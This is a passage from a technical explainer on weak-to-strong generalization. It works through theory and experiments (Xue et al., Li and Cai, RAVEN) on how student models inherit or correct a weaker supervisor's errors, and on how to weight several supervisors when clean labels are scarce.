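In classification, the functions that a linear layer followed by a sigmoid can compute also don't form a convex set. The sigmoid turns a score into a probability, and the average of two sigmoid curves is generally not a sigmoid curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average the outputs of $k$ such layers. This adds an error term to the bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ for a task with $c$ classes.

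With $k = 100$, the smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger ones on four text datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. Results were similar when AlexNet supervised two newer networks on photographs.

However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which contradicts the inequality. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to a failure of realizability, because even students trained on clean labels had considerable test loss. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the strong model trained on clean labels, gain and misfit matched much better. With that substitution, the bound describes how close the student comes to that model rather than to the truth.

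Two other papers from 2025 address the same assumptions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* extends the proof to the KL divergence and keeps the convexity assumption, while *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* derives a misfit bound that does not require convexity.

### What the supervisor misses and the student can learn

Misfit does not explain which errors the student copied, but Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) derive them from the two models' representations in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They also study linear functions on fixed representations with squared error, and add a penalty of strength $\beta$ on large weights.

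They split each representation into two parts. The principal part contains the directions that can be estimated reliably from a sample of the available size, usually those along which the items vary most. The non-principal part contains the rest, which may be thousands of directions with very little variation in each.

For each model, they then build a matrix $P$ from the $n$ items on which the student trains:

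1. Compute the inner product between the principal representations of every pair of items. This gives an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, whose entries are large for items that the model represents as similar.
2. Compute

$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + (\beta + \gamma)I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the effect of the non-principal part, which acts as an additional penalty. Multiplying a list of $n$ labels by $P$ gives the part of them that the model can reproduce from its principal representation. A label pattern with strength $\lambda$ in $\frac{1}{n}K$ keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + \beta + \gamma)$ of its size. If $\beta + \gamma = 0.1$, a pattern of strength 1 keeps 91% of its size and a pattern of strength 0.01 keeps 9%.

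The main result concerns the prediction gap, the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and those of the same model trained on clean labels. With $P_w$ for the weak supervisor, $P_s$ for the strong student and $y$ for the clean labels,

$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \left\| P_s\,(I - P_w)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,y \right\|^2$$

The term $(I - P_w)\,y$ is the part of the clean labels that the supervisor can't reproduce, which is the supervisor's error apart from the sign. Multiplying by $P_s$ keeps only the part of this error that the student can reproduce. The approximation becomes exact as the sample grows, if the representations meet the paper's conditions.

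The invented supervisors are not linear models, so they have no $P_w$, but the second step works on their errors directly. If the penalty is negligible, $P_s$ replaces each error with the average error among the questions the student can't tell apart. For the student that represents both answer and difficulty, the patterned supervisor's error becomes 0.8 on the 250 hard No questions, so the squared error is $0.25 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. For the student that represents only the answer, it becomes 0.4 on all 500 No questions, so the squared error is $0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$. Both values appear in the earlier table. In this case, the prediction gap is the part of the supervisor's error that the student keeps, and the misfit is the part it removes.

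Other students fall between these two and represent difficulty only weakly. Suppose a student learns the average label of the No questions, 0.4, but only a share $r$ of the difference between hard and easy ones. It predicts $0.4 + 0.4r$ for the hard ones and gets them all wrong when $r$ exceeds a quarter. With $\beta + \gamma = 0.1$, this happens when the pattern's strength is above 0.033. A student can therefore learn the patterned error even if it represents difficulty much more weakly than the true answer.

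The formula also fits the linear-probe experiment of Burns and colleagues. A student that copies its supervisor completely has zero misfit and therefore gains nothing.

### Errors that the student fits but does not repeat

A student can fit an error perfectly in training and still not repeat it on new items. This is benign overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training labels without doing worse on new data. Large neural networks can often fit arbitrary labels, so a theory of how students correct errors needs to cover this case. Xue and colleagues point out that the neighbour-based theory of Lang and colleagues does not cover it, because in that theory a student corrects an error only by not fitting it during training.

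The non-principal part of the representation lets the student fit label errors in training without repeating them on new items. It has many more directions than there are training items, and each item's values along them are close to random, so every training item has an almost unique pattern of values. The student can therefore set its weights on these directions to reproduce whatever the principal part doesn't fit in each label. A new item's pattern is nearly orthogonal to all the others, so the same weights contribute almost nothing to its prediction. By contrast, errors that the student can express through its principal representation reappear on new items.

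Xue and colleagues illustrate this with labels $y$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model has one principal feature, which equals $y$. The weak model also has one, which mixes $y$ with independent noise $\zeta$ of the same variance:

$$q = \sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta$$

Both models also have a very large number of random features. With a signal strength of $\eta = 0.6$, the example works out as follows:

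1. The weak model predicts $\sqrt{0.6}\,q = 0.6\,y + 0.49\,\zeta$.
2. Its error is $-0.4\,y + 0.49\,\zeta$, with an average square of $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$.
3. The student trains on the weak model's predictions and fits them almost perfectly. It fits $0.6\,y$ with its principal feature and $0.49\,\zeta$ with the random ones.
4. On new items the random features contribute almost nothing, so the student predicts $0.6\,y$. Its squared error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

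The student therefore repeats the supervisor's tendency to underestimate the size of $y$, because that error depends on something the student represents, but it does not reproduce the noise. If we treat the sign of each prediction as a yes/no answer, the supervisor is about 78% accurate and the student is 100% accurate.

The example also shows why misfit should be measured on new items. It is 0.24 there, equal to the student's gain. On the training items it is close to zero, so someone measuring it on those items would wrongly conclude that the student learned nothing beyond its supervisor's labels.

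This student would do worse with a richer representation. If $\zeta$ were also one of its principal features, the student would repeat the whole prediction $0.6\,y + 0.49\,\zeta$ on new items, and its error would again be 0.40. The same model trained on clean labels would still be nearly perfect. Here $\zeta$ has the role that difficulty has in the invented example.

### Predicting the student's error without labels

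The formula for the prediction gap requires clean labels. Xue and colleagues remove them with an upper bound:

$$\text{prediction gap} \;\leq\; C\,\| P_s(I - P_w) \|_{\text{op}}^2 + o(1)$$

Here $C$ is the average squared label, a constant for a given dataset, and $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as the sample grows. The operator norm $\|\cdot\|_{\text{op}}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, so it describes the labels for which the supervisor's blind spots would harm this student most. In the example with $\eta = 0.6$, the bound is 0.40 and the actual gap is 0.16. A second version of the bound, with an additional $P_s$ on the right, gives exactly 0.16.

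The team tested whether the norm predicts the student's error in three experiments, each with one strong model and many supervisors:

| | Molecules | Moral judgements | General text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Supervisors | 150 small transformers | 22 embedding models | 28 smaller language models |
| Datasets | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | Justice, Commonsense | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA |
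| Fine-tuning | Linear layer only | Linear layer only | Whole model |
| Settings of the metric | Same for all datasets | Same for both datasets | Tuned for each dataset |

Embedding models are language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. In the first two experiments, the representation was the output of the last layer. The third experiment is furthest from the theory because fine-tuning changes the representation. For that experiment, the team instead used the model's activations in all layers before fine-tuning, which it describes as a simple heuristic.

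Computing $P$ for a real model also requires choosing a cutoff for how much a direction must vary to count as principal, and a number that stands for all forms of regularisation, including effects of the training procedure. The supervisors in an experiment shared one pair of values and the strong model had its own, so each experiment had up to four settings.

Xue and colleagues report strong rank correlations between the norm and the student's error in all three experiments. The norm also predicted the student's error better than model size did. Among the smaller supervisors in the third experiment, size predicted the error poorly, while the norm still correlated strongly with it. In the molecule experiment, some supervisors with longer pretraining taught the student better than supervisors twice their size.

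The tuning matters most in the third experiment. For each dataset, the team tried 98 combinations of settings and reported the best result, which somewhat inflates the correlations. Choosing the best combination also requires the students' error rates, so the metric used labels there after all. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets, so tuning doesn't explain the whole result. With 28 supervisors, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. In the second experiment, some combinations also gave lower correlations, though most were still clearly positive. The molecule experiment used one set of values for all datasets.

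None of the three experiments held the supervisors' accuracy fixed. A supervisor with a better representation leaves less for the student to get wrong, which lowers the norm, but it is also more accurate, so the correlation could largely reflect the supervisors' accuracy. The team compared the norm with model size and with the number of principal directions, but not with the supervisor's accuracy. The results are good evidence that the norm tracks the overall quality of supervision, but they do not show that the norm can distinguish equally accurate supervisors with different error structures.

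### What a label-free metric says about one task

The norm depends only on the inputs and the two models, so it is the same for every task on those inputs. Suppose both models in the normal-distribution example also perfectly represent a second quantity $z$ that is unrelated to $y$ and $\zeta$. The prediction gap is 0.16 when the task is to predict $y$, but zero when the task is to predict $z$, because the supervisor makes no errors on $z$. The bound is 0.40 for both tasks.

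For a particular task, the norm therefore gives only an upper bound on the harm from the supervisor's blind spots. If the theory's assumptions hold, a low value is reassuring for any labelling of those inputs. A high value means that this supervisor would mislead this student on some labelling, which may be unrelated to the task. A developer with clean labels for some of the items could compute $P_s(I - P_w)\,y$ on those items, which does depend on the task. Xue and colleagues instead suggest making the metric more specific by computing it from representations of a particular concept, such as honesty.

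The theory also assumes that the supervisor trained on clean labels, so its errors come only from what it can't represent or estimate from its sample. If the patterned supervisor could recognise bad work but had learned from biased labels to approve it whenever it was hard to check, its $P_w$ would not show this. Nor would it show when people misjudge work because of a habit or an incentive. A developer could not compute $P_w$ for a human supervisor anyway, because that requires the supervisor's internal representation of every item.

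## Choosing between supervisors without clean labels

A developer training one student may have several possible supervisors, such as small models of different sizes, human experts or hand-written rules. She has to pick one or decide how much weight to give each one's labels. In the recent preprint *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai prove that knowing the supervisors' own errors is not enough to make this choice, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

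### Transmitted and filtered error

Li and Cai study supervisors whose labels are numbers, and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. All supervisors teach the same student, and its training is linear, meaning that training on the average of two supervisors' labels gives the average of the predictions the student would make after training on each supervisor separately. Training a linear layer on a fixed representation is linear in this sense if it uses squared error and the same settings for every supervisor. Full fine-tuning generally is not, and neither is training with the confidence loss, whose targets depend on the student's own rounded answers.

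In the simplest case, the student has plenty of data and no penalty on large weights, so training finds the function closest to the labels among those it can express. The supervisor's error then splits into a transmitted part, which the student can express and repeats, and a filtered part, which it cannot express. Let $T$ and $F$ be their average squares, and let $A$ be the error the student would have even with clean labels, because it cannot express the whole truth. Then

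$$\text{supervisor's error} = T + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + T, \qquad \text{gain} = F - A$$

If the student can express the truth, $A$ is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise, the gain can be negative. For example, the student that represented difficulty but not the answer can do no better than predict 0.5, so $A = 0.25$. The patterned supervisor's average error is 0.4 on hard questions and 0 on easy ones, so $T = 0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$. The student's error is therefore $0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33$, the value that violated the misfit inequality.

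A penalty on large weights adds a third term, because the supervisor's error can cancel the student's own bias. For example, if the true value is 1 and the penalty makes the student halve every label, the student predicts 0.5 when trained on clean labels and 1 when trained on a supervisor's incorrect label of 2.

### The same errors, different students

Li and Cai give an example with $A = 2$ and two directions, one that the student can express and one that it cannot. One supervisor has a squared error of 8 and the other has 2, so the average is 5. Each supervisor's error lies entirely in one of the two directions.

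| | Student of supervisor 1 (error 8) | Student of supervisor 2 (error 2) | Average student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student filters the large error and transmits the small one | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |
| Student transmits the large error and filters the small one | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 6 |

Students beat their supervisors by 2 on average in the first case and do worse by 1 in the second.

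Knowing each supervisor's average squared error and the average product of each pair's errors would not help the developer choose. In the example, these values are 8, 2 and 0 in both cases. They give the sizes of the errors and the angles between them. Rotating all the errors together leaves these unchanged but changes how much of each error the student can express. Li and Cai prove that, if there are enough directions, the student's error can be anywhere from $A$ to $A$ plus the raw error of the labels it trains on. For supervisor 1, the range is 2 to 10.

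For yes/no labels, the table contains each supervisor's error rate and the share of questions that both get wrong, which are enough to compute accuracy and kappa. Two scattered supervisors, each 80% accurate, have a kappa of 0. The patterned supervisor and a partner that is wrong on 40 of the same hard No questions and on 160 hard Yes questions are also each 80% accurate and have a kappa of 0. But a student that represents answer and difficulty scores 100% after training on either scattered supervisor and 75% after training on either member of the second pair.

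### Weighting supervisors by their raw errors

If the supervisors' errors don't overlap, the mixture with the lowest raw error gives each supervisor a weight inversely proportional to its squared error. Bates and Granger proposed this kind of weighting for combining forecasts in 1969. The following numbers, which follow the pattern of Li and Cai's proof, show how it can fail a student:

| | Transmitted | Filtered | Raw error | Weight by raw error | Best weight for the student |
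|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 9.9% | 90.9% |
| Supervisor 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 90.1% | 9.1% |

The student's error is 0.81 above $A$ with the raw weights, 0.275 above with equal weights, and 0.09 above with the best weights. The raw weights almost discard supervisor 1 because of an error that the student would have filtered out. Li and Cai show that the ratio between the excess errors for the raw and best weights, here about 9, has no upper limit.

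Choosing the supervisor with the largest gain is also a mistake. The gain measures how much a student improves on its own supervisor, so a supervisor with a large filtered error produces a large gain even if it also transmits a lot of error to the student.

Raw error can also mislead a developer who is deciding whether to add a supervisor. Suppose the current supervisor's error is $u + v$, where $u$ is a feature the student can express, $v$ is an unrelated one it can't, and each has an average square of 1. A new supervisor with error $2v$ has twice the raw error, and mixing it in raises the raw error, yet it would transmit no error to a student trained on it alone. A new supervisor with error $u - v$ looks more useful because an equal mixture halves the raw error from 2 to 1, but every mixture still transmits $u$, so the student gains nothing.

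### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

All of these calculations use the true answers. Li and Cai prove with an example that the developer cannot replace them with unlabelled data. Each input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average square of a combination such as $2u + z$ is therefore the sum of its squared coefficients, here $4 + 1 = 5$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two supervisors predict

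$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

so their students predict $s_1 = 2u + z$ and $s_2 = -2u + z$. The truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in the plus world and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in the minus world. The developer sees the same inputs, supervisors and students in both.

In the plus world, the first supervisor's error is $g_1 - (\tfrac12 u + v) = \tfrac32 u + z$, which has an average square of $2.25 + 1 = 3.25$. Its student's error is $\tfrac32 u + z - v$, which has an average square of 4.25, so the gain is $-1$. In the minus world, the supervisor's error is $\tfrac52 u + z + 2v$, which has an average square of $6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25$. Its student's error is $\tfrac52 u + z + v$, which has an average square of 8.25, so the gain is $+3$. The second supervisor has the same numbers with the worlds exchanged.

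| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1: own error, student's error, gain | 3.25, 4.25, −1 | 11.25, 8.25, +3 |
| Supervisor 2: own error, student's error, gain | 11.25, 8.25, +3 | 3.25, 4.25, −1 |
| Error of a student trained on clean labels | 1 | 1 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8 |

To find the best weights, give the first supervisor the weight $t$ and the second $1 - t$. The student then predicts $(4t - 2)u + z$, and its error is

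$$2 + \left(4t - \tfrac52\right)^2 \text{ in the plus world}, \qquad 2 + \left(4t - \tfrac32\right)^2 \text{ in the minus world}$$

These are smallest at $t = 5/8$ and $t = 3/8$ respectively, and each has a minimum of 2. A developer who uses the best weights for the wrong world gets 3.

Any method that uses only unlabelled data behaves identically in both worlds. Its prediction of whether the first supervisor's student will gain is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of them. Whatever weights it returns, its expected error in one world is at least 0.25 above the best possible. Equal weights attain this minimum gap, with an error of 2.25 in both worlds.

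Even if the developer assumes that the student can express the truth, they may not be able to identify the best weights. If the truth is either $\tfrac12 u$ or $-\tfrac12 u$, the gain at weight $t$ is $(2t-1)^2$ in both cases, so the developer knows that training never hurts. But the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

### What disagreement reveals

When a developer subtracts one supervisor's labels from another's, the truth cancels:

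$$g_1 - g_2 = (f + e_1) - (f + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

Here $f$ is the truth and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the supervisors' errors. Disagreement between the supervisors shows how their errors differ but not the error they share, because adding the same function to every error and subtracting it from the truth changes nothing the developer can observe.

The shared error also affects the best weights. In the example, the average of the two supervisors is $z$, so their shared error is $z - \tfrac12 u - v$ in the plus world and $z + \tfrac12 u + v$ in the minus world. Its size is 2.25 in both worlds, but its correlation with the difference between the supervisors has opposite signs. Moving weight towards the first supervisor therefore cancels some of the shared error in the plus world and adds to it in the minus world.

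The same holds for yes/no labels. Two patterned supervisors each answer Yes to about 200 of the 250 hard No questions and disagree on about 80 of them. If the true answer to all 250 were Yes instead, the same labels, with the same disagreements, would come from two supervisors that are 95% accurate, and the student that answers Yes to all 250 would be right.

### How many clean labels close the gap

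The difference between the student's errors under two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_w^2] - \mathbb{E}[s_{w'}^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f\,(s_w - s_{w'})\right]$$

where $s_w$ and $s_{w'}$ are the student's predictions. The developer can compute the first two terms from unlabelled data. Only the last involves the truth, and she can estimate it by multiplying clean labels by the difference in predictions and averaging.

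In the example, the only unknown she needs for choosing weights is the average of $f u$, which is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. If she estimates it from $n$ error-free labels, the student's error is on average $1/n$ above the best possible. With four labels, she does no better than with equal weights, and with 16 the excess error is about 0.06. To know whether the first supervisor's student gains, she instead needs the average of $f v$, since the gain is $1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[fv]$.

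In general, the number of clean labels needed to choose weights grows with the number of independent ways the candidate students differ. With $m$ supervisors, the students differ in at most $m - 1$ independent ways, however many features the student has. Li and Cai prove that the expected excess error falls in proportion to the number of independent differences divided by $n$, and that no method improves on this rate in the worst case.

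The number of labels needed to tell whether a student gains or loses depends on how far the gain is from zero, and halving that distance takes about four times as many. Checking many supervisors at once can require more labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors when the student left out the same part of every supervisor's labels. When the parts left out were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

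Randomly chosen clean labels can also miss rare kinds of questions. If 1% of questions are of a certain kind, a random sample of 100 questions includes none of them 37% of the time.

Li and Cai also compare weak supervision with training on the clean labels alone. Weak supervisors help most when clean labels are few, the truth depends on many of the student's features, and some mixture of supervisors comes close to the truth. In a simulation where a few of the 50 features accounted for most of the truth, training on clean labels alone did better than weak supervision once there were a few dozen clean labels.

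Assumptions can replace some of the clean labels. If the supervisors are linear models and the developer knows their exact training rules, their predictions reveal part of the truth. This may not be enough, because all the supervisors may lack a feature that the student has. Developers also don't have such exact rules for people or language models.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* studies a single weak supervisor under different assumptions. It models the strong model's pretraining and the target task as mixtures of the same hidden concepts in different proportions. In this setting, training on the weak labels does not recover the truth even with unlimited data, and neither does having the strong model rewrite the labels first. A third procedure does, using knowledge of the mathematical form of each concept, but the paper describes it as idealised and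 possibly impractical.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

Label models try to estimate each supervisor's reliability from unlabelled data. Li and Cai trace the approach to Dawid and Skene (1979) and to the data programming of Ratner and colleagues (2016). They describe its central assumption as conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one supervisor's error doesn't make another's more likely.

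In the simplest yes/no version, each supervisor has one accuracy $p_j$. Let $c_{jk}$ be twice the share of questions on which supervisors $j$ and $k$ agree, minus 1. If their errors are independent, $c_{jk} = (2p_j - 1)(2p_k - 1)$, and three supervisors are enough to solve for each accuracy:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

This solution assumes that every supervisor is right more than half the time. Three scattered supervisors agree on 68% of questions, so every $c$ is 0.36 and the formula gives the correct accuracy, 80%. The formula gives a very different result for two patterned supervisors and one scattered one. The patterned pair agree on 92% of questions, and each agrees with the scattered supervisor on 68%.

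| Supervisor | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement | Accuracy of its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, first | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| Patterned, second | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| Scattered | 80% | 70% | 100% |

A developer who gave more weight to the higher estimates would favour the two supervisors whose students do worse.

Li and Cai ask which form of independence is enough for choosing weights. They assume that each supervisor's label is a multiple of the truth plus an error, and that this error is unrelated to the predictions of the other supervisors' students. With at least three supervisors, unlabelled data then determines everything needed except one number, which stays unknown because doubling the truth and halving every multiplier leaves all the labels unchanged. A small set of clean labels is enough to estimate it, and the number needed does not grow with the number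 of supervisors.

Li and Cai's assumption does not follow from the usual one about raw errors, because an error as a whole can be unrelated to the truth while the part that the student transmits is related to it. A developer also cannot verify Li and Cai's assumption from unlabelled data.

### Evidence from real models

All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one, they built sets of ten supervisors and compared the ranking by accuracy with the ranking by value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when the student transmitted much more of some supervisors' errors than of others'. They leave open how far the two rankings differ in practice. Their theory covers only squared error, not accuracy.

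Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested a way of weighting several real supervisors that label unfamiliar data, as a radiologist does when reading scans from a new machine. When a model trained on ordinary photographs labeled corrupted ones, a student trained on its labels did worse than the model itself for 11 of 19 types of corruption. Weak models that differed only in their random starting point also varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so the choice of supervisor mattered more.

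Their method, RAVEN, has two phases:

1. The student trains only on items that all the weak models label the same way, with equal weights.
2. The student trains on all items, while training also adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the student's predictions and the weighted labels.

Without the first phase, the student could reduce that difference by putting most of the weight on whichever weak model it happened to resemble at the start. Jeon and colleagues report improving on the best alternative method by 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on learning preferences. In most cases, the student ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate weak model, although the training objective contains no information about which one that is.

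This is consistent with Li and Cai's proof that no method can succeed for every possible truth. RAVEN can succeed when the weak models are mostly right on the items where they agree, which is plausible if the models differ mainly by chance. Three patterned supervisors would violate this condition. They would agree on the wrong answer for about 128 of the 250 hard No questions and on the right answer for about 2. The student would learn the shared error in the first phase, and the second phase could not correct it because all three supervisors usually make it.
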